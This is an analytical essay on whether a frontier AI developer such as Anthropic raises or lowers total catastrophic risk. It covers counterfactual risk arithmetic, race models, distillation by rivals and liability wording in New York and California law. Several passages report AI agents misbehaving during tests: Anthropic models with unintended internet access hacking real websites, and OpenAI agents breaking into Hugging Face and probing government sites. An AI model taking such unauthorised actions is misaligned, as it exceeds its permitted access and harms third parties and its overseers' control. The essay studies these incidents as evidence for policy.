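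Such evidence could come from events like Enron's bankruptcy. Researchers could study what rivals did after a developer closed, lost its funding or postponed a system, or after a new one such as Anthropic entered. They could also track where a departing developer's resources go. If chip makers cannot quickly raise production, rivals might buy most of the chips that A would have used, but they might not be able to hire A's best engineers or use them as effectively.

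A single replacement rate is less informative for AI than for fuel. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, but two AI systems with similar abilities can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, as A's and B's do. Different parts of a developer's work may also have different replacement rates. If A closed, its customers might switch to B for routine tasks within a day, but B might need a year to match an ability that only A's system had. The replacement rate for that ability may matter far more for catastrophic risk than the rate for routine tasks.

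Early progress in AI also speeds up later progress. A barrel of oil from Shell does little to help another company find more, but a new AI system can show rivals that a method works, attract investors to the whole field and help engineers write the next system. Fuel has a weaker version of this effect. The appeal judges in The Hague described how oil and gas infrastructure is cheap to keep using once it is paid for, which makes it hard for cleaner energy to compete. In both cases, one company's investment can change what others do years later.

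An estimate for AI therefore has to cover when the replacement would arrive as well as whether it would. In the race between A and B, total risk is 17%. Suppose that without A's results to learn from, B would finish a year later, and that another year of safety research would reduce B's failure rate from 20% to 15%. A's difference would then be 17 − 15 = +2 points instead of −3, even though B was certain to replace A. If nobody used the extra year to make B's system safer, the difference would still be −3.

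## Anthropic's entry into frontier AI development

If Developer B learns from A's results, A's entry can raise total risk even though A's system is safer. Much of the debate about Anthropic is over whether something like this has happened. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021, when OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were already trying to build very capable AI. Anthropic now trains some of the most capable systems in the world while warning that such systems could cause a catastrophe.

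### The case for building it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the danger from AI depends heavily on how developers train, test and safeguard their systems. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A careful company could therefore reduce the risk from everyone's AI as well as its own. It could publish safety techniques that others adopt, and its reputation could draw talented staff away from rivals until those rivals matched its practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and makes a claim about the counterfactual difference, that such a company could bring the overall risk below what it would be if the company didn't exist.

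The strategy is not quite Developer A's. In the running example, A lowers total risk by sometimes beating B to first place, whereas Amodei says the Race to the Top does not mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Suppose A came first only 10% of the time. With the same failure rates as before, total risk would be

(0.1 × 10%) + (0.9 × 24%) = 1% + 21.6% = 22.6%.

This is 2.6 points worse than B working alone, because A would make B hurry but would seldom take its place. If A's example also led B to take precautions that cut its failure rate from 24% to 18%, total risk would be 1% + 16.2% = 17.2%, and A's difference would be −2.8 points. To reduce total risk, a company that seldom wins has to improve its rivals' conduct by more than its competition worsens it.

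Amodei admits that while a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, its lead also accelerates the whole field.

### How entry can raise the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes this acceleration. Even if Anthropic's own systems are safe, the company may help other developers build equally powerful ones sooner, without comparable safeguards. Rivals might train on its models' outputs, obtain leaked research or study a model to work out how Anthropic improved it. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to AI in general, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to expand.

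Anthropic returned to the subject in its August report. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, notes that other developers also use Claude to advance their own AI, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. He adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and thinks this is clearly having a large effect on OpenAI. He doesn't measure the effect, but his claim fits the results of the 2026 race experiment.

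Anthropic itself is moving faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the company's typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI models write 80% of its code. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that one group found the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. These figures don't show how much Anthropic speeds up anyone else.

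The gap between companies is better evidence, but it is ambiguous. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This could mean that Anthropic makes little difference to the pace of development, since others would have reached the same point a few months later, or that rivals stay close because they learn from Anthropic so quickly.

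Investment is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Some of the money that went into Anthropic would otherwise have gone to its rivals, so each dollar it raised added less than a dollar to the field. Its chip orders may leave fewer chips for competitors during a shortage, but more for everyone once chipmakers have expanded their factories.

Anthropic says that if its entry did speed up the field, it isn't obvious whether this raises or lowers the risk. Faster progress leaves less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and less time for governments to respond. But it may preserve the lead that democracies have over authoritarian states. Advanced AI may also arrive while developers still use today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals, and before hardware is plentiful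 enough to make progress faster still.

By September, Amodei was less neutral. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve safety. But he thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

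If Amodei is right, the harm from accelerating AI development depends on when it happens. Acceleration in 2022 would have brought forward both the models useful for research and the dangerous systems that follow them, so it need not have shortened the time for study, whereas acceleration in 2026 does. Even the earlier acceleration would have done some harm, because legislatures and international bodies don't speed up when AI development does and would have had fewer years to prepare.

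### How entry can lower it

Against these dangers, Anthropic lists benefits that it says depend on its being among the leading developers. One is safety research, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model partly on an AI's judgements of whether answers follow written principles, and Petri, an open-source tool for testing models' behaviour. Anthropic says these methods are now widely used, but a method that makes a model better behaved also makes it easier to sell. Researchers cited the Constitutional AI paper more than 1,000 times in 2025, which is evidence of influence but doesn't show that a catastrophe has become less likely.

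Anthropic puts particular weight on reducing the burden of precautions. Rivals are more likely to copy a practice, and lawmakers to require it, if a company has shown that it can follow the practice and still compete. An academic laboratory could invent the same safeguard but could not easily show that a company can use it and stay competitive.

Amodei's evidence that Anthropic's example influences other companies comes mostly from his experience of recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices led them to choose it, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this a few times. Outsiders cannot check this account directly, but they can test whether the companies that lose the most candidates to Anthropic are the quickest to copy it, as the account implies.

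Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. His main objection is that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to lead the race on safety, and so draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a poor trade because he regards even Anthropic's best practices as woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example without being in the lead.

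Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has influenced policy. It supported SB 53, a California law that passed and requires developers to disclose more about their most capable systems. It has since backed similar laws in other states, and now says that transparency is not enough and that governments need a way to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. In September 2026, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, then called for similar steps across the industry. It is unknown whether the law or the accord would have been different without Anthropic. Carlsmith, who works there, suspects that he would have pushed harder for regulation than the company did.

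Anthropic's testing failures bear on whether it sets a good example for other developers. According to Mowshowitz, its models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic had been less careful than it thought, and it learned this only when trouble at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. Mowshowitz nevertheless credits Anthropic for publishing embarrassing information that few people would otherwise have learned.

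Anthropic concluded in both reports that its continued work passes a cost-benefit test for society. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the claimed benefits but thinks they fall far short of what he had hoped for, and that the company obviously can't judge the matter objectively. The test also counts benefits that do nothing to lower the chance of a catastrophe. For example, the February report includes discounts of 70–75% for non-profit organisations and tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks. A developer could therefore pass the test while raising total risk.

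### What a race does to caution

Economists and others have tried to use formal models to work out whether a newcomer makes its rivals more or less careful. The best known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

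A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own precautions to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The leader is safe from being overtaken as long as the second figure is at least as large as the first, so the most careful it can afford to be is

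s = Δ ÷ e,

up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.2, the leader takes precautions of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the chance of disaster rises to 75%.

Extra teams tend to shrink the leader's lead over the runner-up. If capabilities are spread evenly at random over some range, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of the range with two teams and a quarter with three. Under the formula, a newcomer that trails the existing top two doesn't change the risk. One that lands between them narrows the lead and raises the risk. One that takes the lead lowers the risk only if its lead over the old leader is larger than the old leader's lead was over its nearest rival. Good intentions don't change this, because the leader's caution is limited by what the runner-up would otherwise do.

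Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next AI model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. In the analytical model, this counts as using part of a lead for precautions. A six-week delay would use half of a three-month lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Anthropic counts publishing detailed evaluations of its models among its benefits, but this finding suggests that doing so could increase the danger. The race model does not, however, include what regulators and the public might do with the same information.

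The formula also applies to shared safety research. Suppose Anthropic finds a way for every team to give up only 0.8 units of speed for each unit of safety, instead of 1. The leader can then raise its safety level to s = 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.625, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 37.5%. This supports Anthropic's emphasis on how much precautions slow a team down.

A different kind of discovery can increase the risk. Suppose Anthropic publishes a technique that prevents a fifth of disasters, however careless the winner is. If nobody reacted, the risk would fall from 50% to 40%. But the technique makes corner-cutting less dangerous, so the runner-up is more willing to try it, and the leader has to reduce its precautions from 0.5 to 0.25 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster becomes 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%, higher than the original 50%. Even a technique that prevented half of all disasters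 would lower the risk only to 45% after developers reacted. The exact figures depend on the model's simple assumptions, but they show why widespread use of a safety method is weak evidence of lower risk.

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once, and only the winner's system can do harm. The 2026 race experiment relaxed the first assumption by letting players move repeatedly and react to the score. Players who fell behind acted less safely, so a leader that pulls away might gain room for caution but also make its pursuer reckless. That recklessness can do harm only if the pursuer's system is also used, as happens now when AI companies finish a few months apart and run their systems side by side.

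### Carlsmith's two judgements

Carlsmith discusses many of these considerations in his November 2025 essay on joining Anthropic. He credits the company with opportunities that a leading developer is unusually well placed to take, such as studying alarming behaviour in its models and supporting suitable regulation. He weighs these against its marginal role in intensifying the race, bringing powerful AI forward and contributing to risky deployment. He judges that the good outweighs the bad, though he is less sure than he would like, and he distrusts any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

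His second judgement is that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in human extinction or disempowerment. This is consistent with the net comparison because it concerns the catastrophes in which Anthropic takes part, and preventing others doesn't reduce their number.

The second judgement is somewhat wider than the proximate-cause probability, because a company could play an important role in a catastrophe that a rival's system caused, for example by making the rival hurry. In the running example, a critic and a defender can agree about every fact even if the critic cites the 7 runs in 100 where A's system or its effect on B's haste leads to a catastrophe and the defender cites −3 points.

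Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence is that someone else may develop it anyway. The defence of Anthropic therefore needs a net comparison of the risk with and without the company, and it fails if the comparison turns out badly. His view that no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk doesn't depend on that comparison. He admits in his essay that a salary and shares in the company might bias him. Such bias would more easily affect the comparison, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic.

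### Choosing the world without Anthropic

Carlsmith notes that imagining the AI industry without Anthropic, as his thought experiment does, also requires imagining what the company's staff would be doing instead. Its safety researchers might have stayed at OpenAI and made that company more careful, or worked for governments and universities. Its engineers might have helped a rival move faster. Carlsmith worries that Anthropic has gathered too much of the field's safety talent in one place, and considers this one reason the thought experiment could mislead.

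The answer matters a lot in the running example. Total risk with A is 17% in every row of the table below, and only the imagined world without A changes.

| What happens if A stays out | Total risk without A | A's difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A reckless third developer takes its place | 25% | −8 |
| B carries on alone | 20% | −3 |
| A's staff join B and make its system safer | 16% | +1 |
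| B progresses more slowly and uses the time well | 15% | +2 |

A's proximate-cause probability stays at 5% and its equal share stays at 8.5 points. The counterfactual difference changes by 10 points, even though A's actions, the safety of its system and what happens in the real world all stay the same.

Assigning probabilities to the baselines quantifies the uncertainty but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the only possibilities are the reckless newcomer and the slower B. If p is the probability of the slower B, expected risk without A is 25 − 10p per cent, which equals 17% when p is 0.8. A's directors could defend its entry unless they thought the slower B was more than 80% likely. Two people who put that probability at 90% and 50% would reach opposite conclusions, and neither could show the other to be wrong.

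People also change the baseline without noticing. Amodei's claim is about a world in which Anthropic never existed. The cost-benefit test in the Risk Reports is about whether the company should continue. Carlsmith compares the present landscape with one without Anthropic, and separately denies that the company should now shut down unilaterally.

Entering and staying can have different effects on total risk. Suppose that total risk is now 17%, but would have been 15% if A had never existed, because B would have been slower and safer. A's entry then raised the risk by 2 points. But B can't unlearn what it has learned from A, so if A closed now, B would carry on alone and the risk would rise by another 3 points, to 20%. In this case A should never have entered, but it should not leave now. Passing a test for continuing therefore doesn't vindicate a developer's decision to enter, since its entry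 may have helped to create the danger that now justifies its staying.

### When one developer slows down

All these baselines take for granted that B will keep building. In 2026, several events put that assumption under some strain.

In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but continued smaller runs. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports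 that the company paused training again in late September, after finding that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

On 14 August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, would keep its strongest model for internal use but was not slowing development broadly. OpenAI was already delaying the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. An analyst told Axios that if Anthropic alone carried on, it would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and in November he announced the six-week delay. He also said that Anthropic would try waiting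 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

This record is a poor test of the claim that rivals would continue regardless. Anthropic's August report came out four days before OpenAI announced its pause, so the report can't have been a response to the pause. Two weeks is too short for customers, engineers or chips to move to a competitor, and OpenAI kept all three. Mowshowitz notes that the United States did not lose to China in that time, which is evidence against the idea that any pause is ruinous but is only weak evidence about a year-long pause.

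The record counts against the simplest form of the claim. Two of the leading developers each delayed some of their most important training within about four months, although each had a strong rival that might have used the time to get ahead. They may have been responding to each other, or separately to the same incidents and pressure from politicians and the public. Anthropic reportedly doubled its pace, which suggests that its delay was a small correction to a much faster programme.

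Amodei still claims that others would carry on. He calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Carlsmith similarly argues that Anthropic's restraint would not lead some developers to stop, because they have indicated that they would go ahead whatever the others did. This is a reply to the view that the race is a dilemma in which every company should stop because all would be better off if all did. Neither argument rules out an agreement to slow down, and Amodei proposes one, first among companies in democratic countries and then with China. He notes that some forms of it would need government support because of legal obstacles.

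"Others will build it if we alone stop" and "others would slow down if we all agreed to" can both be true. The running example already contains the figures for an agreement. If neither A nor B hurried, A's system would fail in 8% of the cases where it came first and B's in 20%, so

total risk = (0.5 × 8%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 14%.

A's presence under the agreement lowers the risk by 6 points compared with B working alone. Racing raises the risk by 3 points compared with the agreement. Entering the field and hurrying once there are separate choices, so A's directors can't use B's 20% to justify racing if an agreement is available. They must also explain why there is a race to slow. In the example, B hurries only because A entered, but OpenAI and Google were competing before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic can be responsible for at most part of the actual haste.

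Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes pacing across the field, which needs common rules, from pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict. A company can pace itself alone, but the effect on total risk depends on its rivals. Suppose A alone decides to slow down, and as a result comes first only 30% of the time and its failure rate falls back to 8%. If B then relaxes as well, total risk is (0.3 × 8%) + (0.7 × 20%) = 16.4%, slightly below the 17% in the race. If B keeps hurrying, total risk is (0.3 × 8%) + (0.7 × 24%) = 19.2%. In both cases, A's own proximate-cause probability falls from 5% to 2.4%. A developer that wants to limit the risk it imposes itself therefore has a reason to slow down before it knows what its rivals will do. To minimise total risk, it would first have to predict their response.

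## When a rival copies a developer's model

Even if a developer slows down and tests its system thoroughly, a rival can use that system's outputs to train a copy with less care. If the copy causes a catastrophe, the first developer's system isn't the proximate cause, but the copy might not have existed without the first developer.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually to give a weaker model some of a stronger one's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million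 and DeepSeek for over 150,000. They concentrated on the abilities that most set Claude apart, such as coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Claude was not the only target. Anthropic reports that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Anthropic's main concern is that copies of Claude will keep its dangerous abilities but probably lose the safeguards meant to stop people from using it to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If a company releases its copy openly, nobody can control who uses it. The concern is plausible, partly because some safeguards, such as monitoring accounts for misuse, are not part of the model and so can't be copied from its outputs. But Anthropic reported no tests of the copies, and the number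 of exchanges doesn't show how much ability each company gained. Anthropic also uses the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the same competitors.

### A third company that copies

Suppose a third company, C, can't build a frontier system from scratch but can copy A's. A comes first without its system failing in 0.5 × 90% = 45% of cases. C then makes a copy with fewer safeguards, which causes a catastrophe 10% of the time. Total risk is

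5% + 12% + (45% × 10%) = 21.5%.

If A stays out, C has nothing to copy and total risk is the 20% from B. A's counterfactual difference has changed from −3 points to +1.5, so A now makes the world more dangerous. Its proximate-cause probability is still 5%, because C's system would cause the additional harm.

The result changes again if C can copy whichever system comes first. C then has a system to copy in 83% of cases with A and 80% without, so total risk is 25.3% with A and 28% without.

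| Percentage points | No copying | C can copy only A | C copies whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk with A | 17 | 21.5 | 25.3 |
| Total risk without A | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| Counterfactual difference for A | −3 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| Proximate-cause probability for A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Risk from A's system or a copy of it | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Equal share for A | 8.5 | 7.2 | 8.4 |

A's equal share falls when C arrives, even though total risk rises and C's system may be a copy of A's. The difference depends on whether C had another system to copy. Other companies saw the same actors on their platforms, which suggests that real copiers often have more than one system to copy. But the first developer to reach a new ability may be the only one they can copy it from for some months.

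### Publishing, selling access and theft

C might also build a dangerous system using a training method that A published. Or C might break into A's computers and steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. If C's system then causes a catastrophe, A's proximate-cause probability is the same as if C had distilled A's model. Most people would judge A differently in each case, depending on how foreseeable the harm was and how much care A took to prevent it.

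A developer that publishes a method should expect its rivals to use it. But C still has to find the chips, data and engineers to build a system with it, and C makes its own decisions about safety. Careful developers can use the method too, and someone else might soon have discovered it anyway. A can't withdraw the method later, so it needs to judge before publishing whether the method will do more to make systems safe or to make them powerful.

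Theft gives C the whole system with all its abilities. But A never agreed to this, and if it guarded the weights well, most people would blame the thief and hardly blame A. A has a weaker excuse if it knew that others wanted the weights and left them poorly protected.

With distillation, A willingly sells access to its system but forbids customers to use it for copying. Since Anthropic's disclosure, no leading developer can plausibly call such copying unforeseeable, so the issue is what each developer does to prevent it. Anthropic says it has built tools to detect suspicious use, tightened checks on some kinds of account and shared information with other companies. It also says that when it bans one account, a new one takes its place. The surest protection is not to sell access at all. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have kept its strongest model for internal use partly because it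 was concerned about speeding up other developers.

Suppose C can copy only A, and A could stop a third of the copying by taking reasonable precautions. The risk from copies would fall from 4.5 points to 3, total risk from 21.5% to 20%, and A's difference from +1.5 points to zero. A's proximate-cause probability would stay at 5%, so a limit on that probability alone would give A no reason to take the precautions.

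If developers are judged by what they could foresee, a company that studies how others might misuse its system makes that misuse foreseeable and may create evidence for a future lawsuit. In an article on tort liability for frontier AI developers, Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage them from investigating and disclosing new risks. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what a reasonable developer would have known, as in Chockler and Halpern's doctor example.

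### When someone else's act breaks the connection

Courts face a similar problem when one person's carelessness gives another the chance to do harm. Often both people's conduct meets the but-for test. The requirement of proximate cause then limits liability to harms closely enough connected to the defendant's conduct. A defendant can argue that a "new intervening act", usually by someone else, broke that connection.

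The classic account is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In one of their examples, someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames to a forest, the thrower caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to go out and a second person deliberately pours petrol on them, the second person caused it. Hart and Honoré think we trace a harm back through normal events, such as the breeze, but stop at a free, deliberate and informed act intended to bring the harm about. An extraordinary coincidence can also break the causal connection.

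On this account, if an attacker deliberately uses C's copy to release a deadly virus, the attacker caused the deaths, and neither A nor C did. If the copy escapes C's control by accident, it is less clear whether C's act relieves A of causal responsibility, because C copied A's system deliberately but didn't intend a catastrophe. The proximate-cause probability is cruder because it depends only on whose system did the harm, not on what anyone intended.

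Hart and Honoré also recognise that people can be liable for giving someone else an opportunity to do harm. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the front door unlocked. A thief came in and stole jewellery, and the English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was the danger that locking the door would have guarded against. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a bus company left a minibus unlocked with the key inside, and a thief drove it away and killed a cyclist. But the same court held that the company was not liable.

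A developer whose weights a rival had stolen could cite the bus company's case. The victims could cite the decorator's case and California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. That might not be enough, because the decorator had a contract with the householder, but a developer has no contract with most of the people it endangers.

Even if a court let the victims sue, it might examine only a small part of the developer's conduct. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI compares AI developers to the driver of a large car. After a crash, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the benefits of driving such a heavy vehicle justified the extra danger to others. The post predicts that courts will likewise check whether AI companies used well-established safety practices, without asking whether they should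 have built that kind of system at all. A court might then consider whether A had secured its weights properly, but not A's decision to build a model that would be so dangerous if stolen. Strict liability, which applies without proof of carelessness, could give A a reason to consider that decision too.

### Leaving the last step to others

A developer can lower its proximate-cause probability by letting someone else run a copy of its system, even if this raises total risk. In the race without C, suppose A stops using its own system and sells a customer the right to make a copy. The copy comes first as often as A's system did, but has fewer safeguards and fails in 14% of those cases instead of 10%. Total risk rises from 17% to (0.5 × 14%) + 12% = 19%, but A's proximate-cause probability falls from 5% to zero because the customer's system now does the harm. A would pass any limit on this measure,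 even though it is still to blame for the added risk.

One remedy is to count every catastrophe to which A contributed, but the same rule would then apply to everyone else. If C can copy only A, A's total would be 11.5 points, made up of A's own 5, C's 4.5, and 2 for the catastrophes A brings about by making B hurry. If neither A nor B could build without one particular chip maker, that chip maker contributed to all 21.5 points. So did the scientists whose published methods both companies use and, to a small extent, the people whose writing trained the models. A regulator that limited each contributor to 6% would have to stop nearly all of them, including some whose work makes AI safer.

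Many defenders of constraints exclude harms that an agent only enables. Doing so avoids this result but leaves the loophole open. Smith's causal wording doesn't settle the matter either, because it would still need a rule for results that come about through another person's choices.

A middle course is to count such harm only if the developer could have foreseen it and reasonably prevented it. If A neglects precautions that would stop a third of C's copying, 1.5 of C's 4.5 points count against A, and its total is 6.5. If A takes the precautions, its total is 5. The customer's copy counts in full, at 7 points, because A could have refused to sell. This approach leaves out most of the scientists and writers, who had no reasonable way to prevent the harm. But A's total depends on which precautions are considered reasonable. If staying out of the field is one of them, A could have prevented all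 of C's copying, and its total is 9.5.

### New York's three wordings

New York's legislators considered three ways of connecting a developer to catastrophic harm. The RAISE Act, a state law on the most capable AI models, began as a bill that the New York State Senate printed in March 2025. Under that bill, harm inflicted by another person counted as a result of a developer's activities only if those activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. This is mainly a test of difference, since it compares how easy or likely the harm would be with and without the developer's activities. But it applies to one attacker at a time, so a developer couldn't subtract catastrophes that it prevented elsewhere.

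The legislature later passed a different version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The phrase covers contribution as well as direct causation. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities also had to be a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer had to have had a reasonable way to prevent or mitigate that conduct.

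These conditions resemble the middle course, but the word "probable" makes them stricter. A theft that A considered possible but unlikely might not have counted, however badly A had guarded its weights. The conditions also applied only to human actors. If C's copy caused the harm without a person directing it, a court might have asked only whether A had materially enabled the harm.

Neither wording will take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces "caused or materially enabled" with California's phrase "materially contribute" and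 drops the conditions for other people's acts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical and their standard as broad.

### "Materially contribute" in California

AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has the full text of SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

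Under this definition, a developer's system need only contribute materially to the harm, not cause it directly. Nothing in the definition lets a developer subtract disasters it prevents. The law's definitions don't cover "materially". In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a case about industrial dust, Britain's House of Lords treated any contribution that was more than negligible as material. If American courts read the word that way, A's contribution to a catastrophe caused by C's copy would probably qualify.

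The definition refers to "a frontier model" twice, once for the developer's work and once for the incident, and doesn't require them to be the same model, so A's work can contribute to an incident that involves C's model. But C's model counts as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes the original training run and later changes that a developer makes to an existing model. This wording fits a stolen model better than a new one trained on another model's outputs. Low cost is one of the main attractions of distillation, so a distilled copy might fall below the threshold. New York's 2025 version avoided this gap by covering models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million.

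SB 53 also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that a model gives out if people can already find it, in substantially similar form, from a public source "other than a foundation model". This is a limited test of whether the model made a difference. A can use the excuse that a textbook or website contains the same instructions, but not that B's model would have given them. Read literally, the exclusion would also apply if the public source were a paper that A had published.

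Another exclusion covers lawful activity by the federal government, regardless of how much the developer contributed. The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

Both laws require developers to report the theft of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or injury. New York's 2025 version would have required a report as soon as a theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That earlier report would be far more useful, because the authorities might still have time to act.

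These definitions determine which risks developers must assess and disclose, not who pays after a disaster. New York's amended law gives victims no new right to sue, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible. If sued under another law, A could therefore still argue that C's act broke the causal link between A's conduct and the disaster.

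### Proposals that would make developers pay

The July text of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's federal bill, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), contained the same three exclusions as SB 53, though Trahan has since revised the bill. She has also proposed a separate liability law, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

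Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives are sponsoring another federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act. The statement released with their outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

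As described, the clause mainly tests direct causation, because it concerns what a developer's own model does. C would be responsible for its distilled copy, and A would not be unless the final text treated the copy as A's model. Victims could argue more easily that a stolen model was still A's. The word "unintended" might also limit the clause to accidents and leave deliberate misuse, such as an attacker using a model to spread a disease, to other laws. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text in November.

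| Wording | Main test | Would harm from C's distilled copy count against A? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, as introduced: "substantially easier or more likely" | Difference, for one attacker | Yes, if the attacker had no similar alternative |
| New York, as first passed: "caused or materially enabled" | Direct causation or contribution | Yes, but if a person inflicted the harm, only if A could foresee and prevent it |
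| California, and New York as amended: "materially contribute" | Contribution | Probably, if the copy is itself a frontier model |
| SAFE AI Act draft: a developer's liability for its models' unintended actions | Direct causation | Probably not |

A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, could hold the first developer responsible for longer. It would treat the developer as the model's manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters it". If C stole A's model and removed the safeguards, the change might be substantial but would hardly be unforeseeable, so A would remain the manufacturer. Distillation fits the wording less well, because C trains a new model and leaves A's unaltered.

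Under the same bill, developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, with shares that reflect each party's actual contribution to the harm. If a copy caused harm, a court would have to decide how much of that harm to assign to the original's developer.

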